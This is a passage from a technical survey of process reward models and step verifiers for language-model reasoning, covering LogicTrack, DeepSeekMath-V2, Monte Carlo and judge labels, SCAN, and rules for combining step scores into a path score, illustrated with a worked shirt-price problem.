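*LogicTrack* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) does this for logic puzzles, tax law and other tasks in ordinary language. The reasoning model writes each step in three parts: the premises it uses, the background assumptions it relies on ("a father is a parent") and the new conclusion. A language model then translates the premises and assumptions into a set of formal assertions Φ, and the conclusion into a statement q. The solver adds the negation of q to Φ. If no assignment of values makes everything in the combined set true, q follows from Φ.

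The shirt problem illustrates the method, although Hu and colleagues did not test it on mathematics. If s is the sale price and p is the original price, the assertions are s = 14.40 and s = 0.4p, and the conclusion is p = 36. No values of s and p satisfy both assertions if p ≠ 36, so the step passes.

The method has a loophole. If the assertions in Φ contradict one another, nothing can satisfy them, and every conclusion passes. Someone who adds the 60% back is in effect assuming that p = 1.6s. With that assumption among the assertions, p = 23.04 follows, and so does p = 36 or any other price. LogicTrack therefore has a second check, which it calls *fidelity*. The assertions must be consistent with one another, each must have a basis in the original premises or in acceptable common sense, and none may come from the question that the model is supposed to answer. The reward for a step combines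 the two checks:

> reward = λ × fidelity + (1 − λ) × verification

The fidelity score is either 0 or 1. The verification score is 1 if the conclusion follows, and 0 if the solver refutes it or repeated attempts at translation fail. If the solver can't decide, the step gets a fixed partial credit α between 0 and 1. Such a step may be sound, so α is not the probability that it is correct. When the reward for a step or the running average falls below a threshold, the model gets the error log and rewrites the step.

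A pass from the solver guarantees that the translated conclusion follows from the translated assertions. A language model must still judge whether the assertions are acceptable and mean what the step means. Each step therefore requires a translation, a solver call and a judgement, plus any repeats.

Many steps never pass. On ProntoQA, a benchmark of simple artificial deductions, Gemini 2.5 answered 99% of the questions correctly, yet 64% of its steps remained unverified. Many of those steps were probably in a form that the translator or the solver could not handle, since it is hard to believe that so much of the reasoning was unsound. Rewriting lowered the unverified share to 47%, but on the tax-law benchmark the share rose from 55% to 68%. It fell for most of the other models and tasks.

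Hu and colleagues also tested each half of the reward alone on the tax-law questions. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy rose from 60.3% to 71.0% with fidelity alone, and to 73.2% with either the solver alone or both. With Llama-3.1-8B, fidelity alone did slightly better than the solver alone. So the fidelity check, which tests the assumptions, produced most of the improvement in final answers that the solver did, though part of the gain may come from giving the model another attempt. The solver affected the share of verified steps much more than fidelity did, as expected, since the solver defines that share.

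For mathematics, *Safe* makes the same kind of check in Lean 4.

### What a step check can miss

A useless step can still deserve R = 1, as "60% of 14.40 is 8.64" does. A solution could contain twenty such lines and get no closer to the answer, as can happen in Game of 24.

**An omitted case.** Suppose someone tries to prove that n² + n is even for every whole number n by writing: "If n is even, n² and n are both even, so their sum is even. Therefore n² + n is always even." The first sentence is true. The verifier can find the error only at "therefore", by checking which cases the first sentence covered. *SOCRATIC-PRMBENCH* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with a differential equation. The second step of the solution fails to substitute a known point to find the constant C, so C is never determined. A PRM flagged the fifth step but missed the original error in the second.

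Suppose the solver of the shirt problem misreads "$14.40 after 60% off" to mean that $14.40 is 60% of the original price, and gets 14.40 / 0.6 = $24. Everything after the first line follows from it, so a verifier has to compare that line with the problem to catch the error. A language model that misreads the problem in the same way will pass the whole solution.

**The formal statement can differ from the step.** If the translator makes the same mistake and writes s = 0.6p, the solver will correctly prove p = 24. The translator can also put the conclusion among the assertions, which makes the proof trivial. LogicTrack's rule against assertions taken from the question partly guards against this.

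To measure how often verifiers miss such faults, Li and colleagues had GPT-4o insert 20 kinds of error into correct solutions, producing 2,995 flawed paths. The best PRM scored 68.0 out of 100 overall. Five language models prompted as judges, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3-mini, scored 73 to 78 on paths where the solution contains an incorrect check of its own work. They scored 63 to 70 on omitted sub-problems, 53 to 59 on steps that gathered redundant information, and 52 to 62 on restatements that were inconsistent with the original problem. Errors that a model inserts on request may differ from those models make by accident, so these scores are better evidence of which faults are hard to detect than of how often a verifier would miss them in practice.

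The score for redundancy is low partly because a redundant step contains no error, so a verifier that passes it has answered the retrospective question correctly.

### Proofs

A proof problem states its conclusion in advance. Every attempt ends with the same claim, so a program has no final answer to compare and no successful rollouts to count. Valid and invalid proofs differ only in their steps. A computer can check these steps if the proof is formal, but an informal proof needs a reader who can judge it.

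Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a language model to be that reader. They collected 17,503 competition problems that require proofs, had a model write candidate proofs, and asked mathematicians to grade a sample. A grade of 1 means complete and rigorous, 0.5 means sound overall with minor errors or omitted details, and 0 means fatally flawed. These are grades for whole proofs, so a 0.5 does not mean that the proof has an even chance of being valid. The verifier writes a list of problems it found and then a grade s′. If the mathematicians' grade is s, its reward is

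> 1 − |s′ − s|

provided that the format is correct. The trouble with this reward is that it ignores the list. A verifier can give a bad proof the right grade for a fault that it made up, and still get full marks. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a second model, a *meta-verifier*, to judge whether the faults on the list exist and justify the grade. They multiplied the verifier's reward by this judgement. The average quality of its critiques, as graded by the meta-verifier, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its grades remained as accurate as before.

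The same pair of models later replaced the human graders. The verifier analyses a new proof many times, and the meta-verifier examines every analysis that reports a fault. If the meta-verifier confirms enough of the lowest-scoring analyses, the proof gets that lowest score. If it confirms none of the reported faults, the proof gets a 1. Shao and colleagues report that these labels agreed well with expert judgement. However, if the verifier never detects a certain kind of fault, proofs with only that kind of fault will enter its next training set labelled "correct".

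The verifier's grade then served as the reward for training a proof generator. The generator also had to grade its own proof, and it received a higher reward for an accurate assessment than for a false claim of success. Without such training, models tended to rate their own proofs as correct even when the verifier easily found flaws.

For the hardest problems, they started with 64 proofs and had the model analyse each one 64 times. They kept the best proofs, had the model revise them to address the reported faults, and repeated this for up to 16 rounds or until a proof passed all 64 checks. If each check has an independent 10% chance of catching a given fault, the fault gets past all 64 about once in 850 attempts. At 5%, it gets past about once in 27. But the checks all come from one model, so a fault that this model cannot detect will pass every check. The rule can also reject good proofs.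 If each check had a 2% chance of a false alarm, a flawless proof would pass all 64 only 27% of the time, which is one reason why false alarms matter so much.

Mathematicians graded the top-scoring proofs. The system fully solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and four of the six from the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90. In the same work, the model also beat GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 91 easier problems, but this is weaker evidence because the judge was the verifier that had trained the model. The proofs of the fully solved competition problems had passed all 64 checks, and on the others the model had usually identified real faults in its own proofs. That is encouraging, although the three competitions contain only 24 problems in total.

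## When do the two kinds of evidence disagree?

A completer can recover from a false step or fail after a true one, so the forecast V and the check R can disagree in either direction. The table gives invented success rates for two completers that continue the shirt problem after one written step. The careful completer usually tests a price before answering, while the careless one never does.

| Step written after the problem | R | V, careful | V, careless |
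|---|---|---|---|
| (nothing yet) | – | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| "0.4 times the original price is $14.40." | 1 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| "The shirt costs $14.40 and the discount is 60%." | 1 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| "60% of 14.40 is 8.64." | 1 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| "The original price is 14.40 / 0.6 = $24." | 0 | 0.70 | 0 |
| "The answer is $23.04." | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The equation with 0.4 is valid and promising. The restatement of the data is valid but makes no progress, so V does not change. "60% of 14.40 is 8.64" is also valid, but it makes a careless completer more likely to add 8.64 to 14.40, which gives $23.04 again.

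The $24 line is invalid, but it is promising for the careful completer, which calculates that 60% off $24 leaves $9.60 instead of $14.40, discards the line and divides by 0.4. The line is unpromising for the careless completer. "The answer is $23.04" is also invalid, and it is unpromising for both completers because it ends the solution.

A path can also reach $36 through two errors that cancel:

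1. The sale price is 60% of the original, so the shop took off 40%.
2. To undo a discount, divide by the share taken off: 14.40 / 0.4 = $36.

Line 1 misreads the problem and line 2 uses a false rule. The text never corrects either error, yet V is 1 at the end. After line 1, a completer that applies the correct rule divides by 0.6 and gets $24, which is wrong, so V at that point is higher for a completer that tends to use the false rule.

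Zhang, Zheng and colleagues had people read solutions that reached the correct answer. The readers found errors in 5.1% of these solutions on GSM8K, 11.9% on MATH, 27.4% on OlympiadBench and 43.4% on Omni-MATH. These figures don't distinguish errors that were later corrected from errors that cancelled each other out.

### The same verifier trained on different labels

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues tested how much the choice of label matters by training the same 7-billion-parameter model on three kinds of labels. Two kinds covered the same 860,000 solutions: hard Monte Carlo labels from eight rollouts per step, and labels from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct acting as a judge. The third kind was the human labels in PRM800K. They also trained a fourth model on the older Math-Shepherd data.

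They tested each model on ProcessBench and on best-of-8 selection, where they scored a solution by the product of its step scores. They also measured how often each model located the error in ProcessBench solutions that reach the right answer through a wrong step.

| Training labels | Samples | Best-of-8 (%) | ProcessBench F1 | Error located despite right answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo, Math-Shepherd data | 440,000 | 64.3 | 28.9 | 3.8 |
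| Monte Carlo, new data | 860,000 | 65.9 | 40.1 | 22.2 |
| Judge, new data | 860,000 | 65.3 | 46.5 | 26.2 |
| Human, PRM800K | 264,000 | 64.9 | 56.5 | 38.2 |

Apart from the Math-Shepherd model, the models rank in opposite orders on best-of-8 and on the two error-finding tests. Human labels produced the best error detector from the fewest samples, although they cover only MATH problems.

The cleanest comparison is between Monte Carlo and judge labels, because both sets cover the same solutions. The result depended on how hard the problems were. In the longer version of the study, the model trained on Monte Carlo labels detected errors better on the easier GSM8K problems, with an F1 of 74.0 against 60.9 for the model trained on judge labels. On the harder Omni-MATH problems, its F1 was 19.8 against 36.1, and it accepted only 54.4% of the fault-free solutions, against 95.4%.

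The four cases suggest why. On easy problems, a completer nearly always succeeds after a true step, so repeated failures are good evidence of an error. On olympiad problems, all eight rollouts may fail after a true step, and the verifier then learns to flag true steps. This can't be the whole explanation, because the model trained on Math-Shepherd data flagged too little on Omni-MATH, passing 95.0% of the fault-free solutions but locating only 4.0% of the errors.

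### What best-of-N rewards

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues conclude from the reversed order that best-of-N is a misleading test for a verifier meant to check steps. Only the final answer of the chosen solution counts in this test, so a verifier is not penalised for ignoring faulty steps and favouring plausible answers. If it instead gives a solution with a right answer a lower score because of a false step, it may end up choosing a solution with a wrong answer.

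A perfect step checker can choose a right answer whenever at least one of the eight solutions has no errors. It misses a right answer only when every right answer in the batch comes with faulty reasoning. If 43.4% of right-answer solutions are faulty, as on Omni-MATH, and the faults are independent, the chance that all of them are faulty is 43.4% with one right answer in the batch and about 8% with three. (One model's solutions often share an error, so the real figure for three is probably higher.) Actual verifiers are far from perfect, and a moderately good one can miss right answers more often by rejecting a flawed right answer in favour of a wrong answer whose error it missed.

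The evidence for the reversal is weaker than the table suggests. The Monte Carlo model leads the human-label model by only one point on best-of-8, and about two thirds of that lead comes from one of the seven benchmarks, Minerva Math. The Math-Shepherd model is last on every measure. All four models also did worse than a majority vote, which got 66.2%. The differences in error detection are much larger, and they support the more modest claim that best-of-8 accuracy is weak evidence of whether a verifier can find errors.

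### Keeping the solutions on which both labels agree

As a remedy, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues propose *consensus filtering*, which keeps a solution for training only if the judge and the Monte Carlo labels place the first error at the same step. About 40% of the 860,000 solutions, or 350,000, remained. A model trained on the remaining solutions scored 65.7% on best-of-8 and 46.3 on ProcessBench, practically the same as the 46.5 scored by a model trained on the full set of judge labels. Filtering saves work only in training, because all 860,000 solutions still needed both rollouts and a reading by the judge.

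The benefit was much larger with a starting set of 3 million solutions, of which 1.5 million were kept. F1 rose from 40.2 to 66.5 with hard labels, ten points above the model trained on human labels, and best-of-8 accuracy rose from 65.4% to 67.2%. With soft labels, F1 rose only to 49.3.

The soft labels probably gained less because the filter removes whole solutions but leaves the labels in the others unchanged. A correct step from which three of eight rollouts succeed still has a soft label of 0.375, which is a reasonable estimate of V but a poor label for correctness. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues make the same argument, and they found a similar effect with hard labels on the unfiltered data. F1 fell from 40.2 to 29.5 when they required more than seven eighths of the rollouts to succeed instead of at least one. The lower cutoff gives a crude forecast, but it better indicates whether the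 step is correct.

The filter keeps many valid but unpromising steps in the training set, but removes nearly all the errors that a completer easily repairs. With the careless completer, "60% of 14.40 is 8.64" has a V of 0.10. The hard label is still 1 in 57% of cases, so it often agrees with the judge and the solution can survive. With the careful completer, the $24 line has a V of 0.70, and the chance that all eight rollouts fail is less than one in 10,000. The hard label is therefore almost always 1, but the judge marks the line as an error, so the filter discards the solution.

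### Errors that the completer places too early or too late

In *SCAN*, Ding, Shi and colleagues (2025) ran Monte Carlo labelling on the 3,400 ProcessBench solutions with four completers of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. They compared the first step from which no rollout succeeded with the first error marked by people. If the completer's step comes earlier, the completer failed after a correct step, which they call *under-estimation*. If it comes later, the completer recovered from the error until further errors made recovery too hard, which they call *over-estimation*.

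They also sampled 16 answers to each bare question and called the share that were correct the completer's *self-confidence*, which is V before any step has been written. Under-estimation occurred mostly on questions with low self-confidence. Over-estimation occurred mostly on questions with high self-confidence for the stronger Qwen completer, but was spread more evenly for Llama.

A completer can therefore mislabel steps when a question is too hard or too easy for it. On a hard question it may fail even from a correct prefix, and on an easy one it may reach the right answer even from a prefix that contains an error. Its labels are most accurate in between, where it can finish a correct solution but cannot recover from an error.

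Their method, SCAN, applies rollouts only to wrong-answer solutions of questions on which the completer has high self-confidence. Because the true error tends to lie shortly before the place where all rollouts fail, steps within two of that place get a softened label:

> label = min(V after the step / V of the bare question, 1)

Steps further ahead of that place keep the usual hard label. On ProcessBench, the method lowered the share of noisy labels from 56.2% to 19.1% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and from 51.8% to 29.4% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct. Some of this reduction must come from leaving out questions that are hard for the completer, so the figures don't show that labels for those questions improved.

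A verifier trained on 101,000 such samples, with a 1.5-billion-parameter completer, had an average F1 of 56.8, about equal to the 56.5 of one trained on human labels. With 197,000 samples and two more completers, it reached 59.1. The gain over human labels came from the easier problems. F1 was 80.9 against 68.2 for human labels on GSM8K, but 45.9 against 50.7 on OlympiadBench, where the verifier passed only 47.8% of fault-free solutions.

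Ding and colleagues also found that their verifier matched the 7-billion-parameter PRM from Zhang, Zheng and colleagues on best-of-8 (70.1% for each, over four benchmarks), although that PRM had an F1 of 73.5. They attribute the gap to the source of the labels, because rollouts are a good guide to the quality of a whole solution, but a strong judge can identify which step went wrong.

SCAN does not address errors in solutions that reach the right answer. It uses right-answer solutions to high-confidence questions as fully correct examples without checking their steps, so a solution with two errors that cancel out would enter the training data labelled "correct". Ding and colleagues list this as a limitation of the method.

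### Rollouts that repair the step they are supposed to test

A step can be over-estimated when a later step in the rollout corrects it, and this correction is visible in the rollout's text. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to check every successful rollout for a later step that explicitly corrects the step under test. If there is one, the rollout counts as a failure for the step under test.

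Suppose the careful completer writes eight rollouts after "14.40 / 0.6 = $24", and six reach $36. The ordinary soft label is 0.75 and the hard label is 1. If the completer retracts $24 as a mistake and starts again in all six successful rollouts, the correction changes both labels to 0. The correction depends on an explicit retraction, so it would miss the two errors that cancel.

On the human-labelled test steps of PRM800K, this correction improved the F1 of the labels for all seven models that generated rollouts. With the 7-billion-parameter judge, the largest gain in F1 was for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, from 0.521 to 0.685, while accuracy rose from 61.0% to 68.2%. About a third of that judge's labels still disagreed with the human ones.

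In many of the remaining disagreements, a true step is followed by failure. Reading the rollouts can't settle these cases, because a later mistake is not evidence against an earlier step. Xie and colleagues deal with them during training. They train a verifier, have it rescore its own training steps, and replace a label with the verifier's score if the two differ by more than a threshold. They then repeat this with smaller thresholds. Average F1 on ProcessBench was 30.4 with ordinary Monte Carlo labels, 44.3 after the correction for repairs, and 57.4 after the relabelling.

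Best-of-8 accuracy also rose, from 71.5% to 74.7% and then 75.9%, about the same as a majority vote (75.8%). Error detection and selection improved together here, which is further reason to doubt that the reversed order found by Zhang, Zheng and colleagues is a general rule.

Xie and colleagues show two solutions in which the ordinary Monte Carlo verifier misjudged a step. It gave 40.3 out of 100 to a step that correctly converts 212 in base 3 to 23 in base 10, and 88.9 to a step that treats 481 as prime, although 481 = 13 × 37. They attribute the low score to the limits of the completer and present the high score as a false positive.

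The scores in these examples look wrong as forecasts of eventual success, as well as judgments of validity. After the correct conversion, only a subtraction and one more conversion remain, and a capable completer should nearly always get these right. In the other solution, the verifier gives 58.9 to the final line, which states a wrong answer and therefore has V = 0.

### Measuring a step's contribution by a ratio

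The soft label mixes the effect of a step with the difficulty of its question. Sun, Du and colleagues (2025), in *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model*, try to separate them by dividing one success rate by another:

> contribution of step t = V after step t / V of the bare question

They label the step correct if the ratio is above 0.5. They chose this threshold by comparing the ratios of 1,000 steps from PRM800K with the human labels. Some steps that people had marked wrong still had successful rollouts, so their usual hard label would have been "correct". Steps with higher ratios were more often correct.

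SCAN divides by the same quantity, but does so to soften labels near an error. GenPRM, described in the previous section, compares V after a step with V just before it, instead of with V for the question alone.

The invented rates for the shirt problem show that the ratio corrects for the question's difficulty but not for the completer's habits. With the careless completer, the restatement of the data gets 0.50 / 0.50 = 1, so it passes, as a valid step should, even though V is only 0.50. But "60% of 14.40 is 8.64" gets 0.10 / 0.50 = 0.2 and fails, although it is true. With the careful completer, the $24 line gets 0.70 / 0.90 = 0.78 and passes, although it is false.

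The choice of baseline also causes problems on hard questions. Suppose V is 0.1 for the bare question, rises to 0.9 after several good steps, and falls back to 0.1 after an error. Dividing the new V by the bare question's V gives 1, so the erroneous step passes, but dividing it by the previous step's V gives 0.11, so the step fails.

Sun, Du and colleagues also replace the plain count of successes with a sum weighted by the log-perplexity of each rollout, averaged over two completers. They want to reduce the effect of chance when there are few rollouts. But log-perplexity is higher for less probable text, so the printed formula gives more weight to the successes that the completer was less likely to generate. It is hard to see why that should give a better estimate of V.

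They labelled 50,000 steps in this way and trained a 1.5-billion-parameter verifier on them. When the verifier chose among 128 solutions to each MATH500 problem, it did better than verifiers trained on much larger sets:

| Generator | Math-Shepherd labels | PRM800K labels | Contribution labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B-it | 34.6% | 35.8% | 38.0% |
| Phi-3-mini, 3.8B | 48.8% | 56.2% | 57.2% |

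The 50,000 labels are therefore very efficient for selecting answers. This test grades only the answers, so it does not measure how well the labels would work for finding errors.

### Noise, or a different quantity?

Xie and colleagues call step correctness an intrinsic property of a reasoning path, so it should not depend on which model continues the path. If the goal is to measure validity, they are right, and a Monte Carlo label of 0.70 on the $24 line is wrong.

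If the target is eventual success with the careful completer, 0.70 is the correct value, and correcting it for repairs would introduce an error. Likewise, a search program that runs the careless completer should give "60% of 14.40 is 8.64" a low score, even though a tutor should not mark that line wrong. The label noise that Ding and colleagues and Xie and colleagues report is disagreement with human judgements of steps, so it measures how badly rollouts estimate R, not how badly they estimate V.

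Some errors are noise for either target. Eight rollouts give only a rough estimate, an answer key may be wrong, and a trained verifier can misestimate its own completer's chances, as the example with 481 suggests. Fresh rollouts would help distinguish these errors from real differences between V and R. If 70 of 100 new rollouts from the $24 line reach $36, the label of 0.70 was a good forecast and the disagreement with the judge is real. If only five do, the label was wrong both as a forecast and as a check.

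Zhang, Zheng and colleagues use both readings. They treat Monte Carlo scores as a noisy way to train a step checker, but they note in an appendix on search that choosing the most clearly correct step each time may not lead to the right answer. They consider forecasts of success better suited to search, and suggest that search programs combine the two scores.

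## How do many step scores become one score for a path?

Both kinds of verifier score each step, but best-of-N needs a single score for each path. A *step aggregation* rule combines the step scores into one, and changing the rule can change which solution is selected even when every step score stays the same. *StrictPRMBench* (Zheng, 2026) therefore tests the rule separately from the verifier.

For example, a verifier might score two solutions to the same problem. Path A has twenty steps, each scored 0.95. Path B has five steps, with 0.50 for the third and 0.95 for the other four.

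| Rule | Path A | Path B | Prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.36 | 0.41 | B |
| Minimum | 0.95 | 0.50 | A |
| Mean | 0.95 | 0.86 | A |
| Geometric mean | 0.95 | 0.84 | A |
| Last score | 0.95 | 0.95 | neither |

(The geometric mean of T scores is the T-th root of their product.) Which rule is right depends on what the scores estimate.

### Multiplying checks

A path is valid only if all its steps are. By the chain rule of probability,

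> P(path valid) = P(step 1 correct) × P(step 2 correct | step 1 correct) × … × P(step T correct | steps 1 to T − 1 correct)

Fadeeva, Li and colleagues (2026) define their path score this way in *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency*. They note that the condition fits the usual training data, which stop at the first error. Chen and colleagues write the same product without the condition, which amounts to assuming that errors in different steps are independent.

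Suppose one step takes $14.40 to be 40% of the shirt's original price, not 60%, and a verifier gives this reading an 80% chance of being correct. The next step divides by 0.4, which is correct if and only if the reading is correct. If the verifier scores each step separately, it should give both steps 0.8, and the product is 0.64. If it scores the second step assuming the first is correct, it should give the second step 1, and the product is 0.8, the actual chance that the solution is valid.

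With separate judgements, the chance that all steps are correct can be as high as the lowest step score if the errors coincide, as they do here. It can be as low as one minus the sum of the steps' error probabilities, or zero if that is negative. The range is 0.30 to 0.50 for path B and 0 to 0.95 for path A, so without the condition, the scores alone don't determine which path is more likely to be valid. Using the product assumes that errors are independent, and using the minimum assumes that they overlap completely.

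If the training labels apply to whole prefixes instead of single steps, the last score already covers the whole path, and multiplying the scores would count uncertainty about early steps several times.

### The length effect

If 0.95 is an accurate conditional probability, the product correctly ranks path B higher, because twenty steps with a 5% risk each have a 64% chance of containing at least one error. But if a verifier gives 0.95 to steps that are correct 99.5% of the time, all twenty are correct in 90% of cases, while the product is only 36%. The product then penalises path A merely for being long.

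The number of steps also depends on where the blank lines fall. If a program splits a step that scored 0.95 into two, a consistent verifier should give each half about 0.975, so that their product is still about 0.95. If the verifier gives each half 0.95 instead, their product is about 0.90, and the path's score drops even though the text is the same.

Zheng measured how often deleting a necessary step changes which solution is selected, using seven verifiers and fixed pools of 32 solutions to GSM8K and MATH500 problems. For each pool, Zheng took the solution that a default rule ranked first, deleted a necessary step, rescored the shortened copy, and put it into the pool in place of another solution. If a path's score is the product of its step scores, the deletion removes a factor below 1, so the shortened copy can outrank the original. With the geometric mean, the copy can outrank the original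 only if the deleted step scored below average or the remaining scores rise.

The selection changed more often under the product than under the geometric mean in all 14 combinations of verifier and benchmark. The difference averaged 9.6 percentage points, ranged from 0.7 to 26.7, and was statistically significant in 11 of the 14 combinations. The product was also less stable than the minimum (by 10.1 points) and the last score (by 12.7).

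With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen PRM, the effect was small enough that it could be chance. In the 397 GSM8K pools where the replacement didn't remove a winning solution, the selection changed in 12 under the product and 7 under the geometric mean. On the original MATH500 pools, the product chose a right answer for 372 of 500 questions and the geometric mean for 369. The two rules chose different solutions for 216 of the 500 questions, but for 149 of those 216, both answers were right. So with a good verifier, the choice between these two rules matters more to someone who will read the reasoning than to someone who only needs the answer.

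### The weakest step and the average step

Taking the minimum avoids multiplying many scores slightly below 1 into a low path score, though a long path still has more chances to receive one unusually low score. The minimum also depends only on the lowest score, so a path with one step at 0.50 and the rest higher ties with a path whose steps are all at 0.50.

The mean of retrospective scores is the expected share of correct steps, whether or not the errors are independent, but it is a poor measure of validity. A path with nineteen steps at 0.99 and one at 0.01 has a mean of 0.94, although it is almost certainly invalid. *Grounding the Score* (2026), which covers problems with images, uses the geometric mean on the grounds that it is sensitive to any low-scoring step. This sensitivity falls as paths get longer: the geometric mean is 0.39 for a path with four steps at 0.99 and one at 0.01, but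 0.79 for the twenty-step path above. One alternative tried in that paper divides the position of the first wrong step by the number of steps. It gives 0.9 to a ten-step path that first fails at step 9 and 0.2 to one that first fails at step 2, though neither path is valid.

For step validity scores, *Evaluating Mathematical Reasoning Beyond Accuracy* (2024) found the minimum much better than both means. For redundancy scores, where the maximum takes the place of the minimum, the means were slightly better. The paper suggests this is because the redundancy scores were less accurate and averaging reduced the noise.

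Fadeeva and colleagues found smaller differences when they sampled 25 solutions per question and weighted each solution's vote by its path score. Average accuracy over five benchmarks was 61.1% with the minimum, 59.4% with the product and 56.9% with the mean. The minimum's lead over the product came entirely from one benchmark, a set of 100 logic puzzles. On the other four, the two were within half a point.

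Zhang, Gao and colleagues chose the minimum because a single error invalidates a proof, although the mean did slightly better in their tests. That is a good argument for taking the minimum of retrospective scores, but their model was trained on Math-Shepherd's forecasts, and a low forecast halfway through a path is not itself an error.

### The last forecast

A forecast already takes in every step written so far. Suppose the forecasts along a four-step path are 0.5, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9. Their product is 0.22, although the verifier gives the finished path a 90% chance of being right. Multiplying treats "the path ends in the right answer" as four separate events when there is only one. A valid product would use the changes between forecasts:

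> 0.5 × (0.6 / 0.5) × (0.8 / 0.6) × (0.9 / 0.8) = 0.9

All the terms cancel except the last forecast. The minimum, 0.5, is the chance of a correct answer after the first step, before the model wrote the steps that raised it. A second path that stays at 0.75 throughout would score higher under the product, the minimum and the mean, even though it is less likely to be right.

The last step's score is a poor choice for the path score when scores are retrospective, because it covers only that step. *VersaPRM*, which defines its scores as step correctness, still lists using the last score as one of three possible rules.

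Two papers found roughly the pattern this argument predicts. In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024), the last score did not do very well for verifiers trained on human step labels but did much better for those trained on Math-Shepherd-style labels. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters* (2024) reports that the last score beat the minimum and the product for a PRM trained on soft Monte Carlo labels. Taking only the last score uses the PRM as an ORM, yet this PRM still did better than an actual ORM. The paper suggests that training on every step may help mainly by giving the model better internal representations.

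### How well the rule predicts the results

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues make the same theoretical argument and tested it on best-of-8 selection. They conclude that the last score is significantly better for verifiers trained on Monte Carlo labels, and that the product and the minimum are better for those trained on human or judge labels. These are their average accuracies over seven benchmarks, with solutions from the 7-billion-parameter generator:

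| Verifier | Training labels | Last (%) | Product (%) | Minimum (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen model, Math-Shepherd data | Monte Carlo | 65.4 | 64.3 | 64.9 |
| Math-Shepherd's own PRM | Monte Carlo | 64.1 | 64.2 | 64.5 |
| RLHFlow-PRM-Mistral-8B | Monte Carlo | 63.9 | 64.2 | 63.4 |
| RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B | Monte Carlo | 63.1 | 64.9 | 63.5 |
| Qwen model, PRM800K | Human | 64.7 | 64.9 | 65.6 |
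| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Judge and Monte Carlo in agreement | 66.1 | 67.6 | 67.1 |

The results fit the theory for the two verifiers that start from the same Qwen model but differ in their training data. The last score is best for the one trained on Monte Carlo labels, and the minimum is best for the one trained on human labels. But the last score is best for only one of the four verifiers trained on Monte Carlo labels.

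Much of the discrepancy comes from one multiple-choice benchmark, MMLU STEM, where the last score trailed the product by 5.5 points for both RLHFlow verifiers. One possible reason is that the last line of a multiple-choice solution often just names a letter, which verifiers trained on ordinary mathematics answers may score badly. On the other six benchmarks, the last score has the highest average for three of the four Monte Carlo verifiers.

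With solutions from a 72-billion-parameter generator, however, the last score was not the best rule for any of the four. The Qwen model trained on Math-Shepherd data got 69.3% with the last score, 69.5% with the product and 69.4% with the minimum. The conclusion about Monte Carlo labels is therefore stronger than these numbers support, although the theory behind it is sound. The rules may differ so little because a forecast that drops sharply at an error usually stays low, so all three give the path a low score. Real forecasts are also noisy, so earlier scores can add information that would be redundant if the last forecast were perfect.

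Some groups depart from the theory in practice. Ding and colleagues trained on Monte Carlo labels but scored each path by its minimum step score in their main experiments. This choice is easier to defend because they had adjusted the labels to locate errors. They got better answers when they added the minimum scores of all solutions that shared an answer and chose the answer with the largest total than when they chose the single solution with the highest minimum.

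### Giving later steps more weight

Between the mean and the last score lies a weighted average. Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *STEP*, tested one on multiple-choice questions without using a PRM. They cut a finished solution after each step, appended the words "Final Answer:", and recorded the probability q that the model gave to the option it eventually chose. The path's score is

> Σ wᵢ qᵢ / Σ wᵢ, where wᵢ = e^(β × i / T)

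With β = 0, this is the plain mean. With β = 5 and five steps, the last step gets 64% of the weight. In tests with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, AUROC rose as β went from negative to positive, then levelled off when β reached about 5 to 10. Yu, Zeng and colleagues think AUROC stops rising because the model's confidence in its choice is nearly at its maximum by the final steps, whether or not the choice is right.

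The weighted mean beat the plain mean for both models on all four benchmarks, but only by 0.1 to 0.8 AUROC points. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on MMLU, AUROC was 54.0 for output entropy, 75.2 for the plain mean and 75.9 for the weighted mean, so nearly all of the gain over output entropy came from using the steps at all. The experiments sampled only one solution per question, so the AUROC is pooled across questions and can't show whether the weighting would help best-of-N.

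A learned aggregator fits the whole rule to data instead of a single number β. Liu and colleagues' *Safe* uses a small recurrent network that processes the scores in order. In principle, such a model could learn that a verifier's score of 0.95 should be read as 0.995, or that a low score matters more near the end. But if it is trained to predict whether the final answer is correct, its output estimates that, even when all its inputs are retrospective scores.

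### Scoring a path before it is finished

When a search program compares candidates for the next step of one prefix, the earlier steps' scores are the same for every candidate. Multiplying the step scores therefore ranks the candidates by the new step's score alone, which does not measure whether the step helps solve the problem. In an example from Fadeeva and colleagues, the problem is to find how many terms derived from a sequence can all be prime. Beam search with a step checker keeps writing out terms of the sequence, up to the 21st, and never reaches the argument about primes, even though the steps shown each score between 0.999 and 1.000.

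They derive the missing factor from the chain rule. The goal is to sample paths with probability proportional to the generator's own probability times the path's validity score raised to a power α. With α = 1 and a calibrated verifier, this gives exactly the generator's valid solutions, in their natural proportions. Each next step must then have a probability proportional to

> P(step) × R(step)^α × F(prefix including the step)

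Here P is the generator's probability, R is the step's retrospective score, and F is the average, over the generator's continuations, of the product of the remaining step scores raised to the power α. The forecast F therefore comes from the same product as the retrospective check, but it predicts whether the continuation will be valid, not just whether its answer will be right.

Computing F would take too many rollouts, so they train a predictor of the final answer's correctness, using ten continuations per prefix, and raise its output to the power α as well. The result can differ greatly from F. If half of the continuations are perfectly valid and half are worthless, F is 0.5 for any α above 0, but 0.5 raised to an α of 10 is about 0.001.

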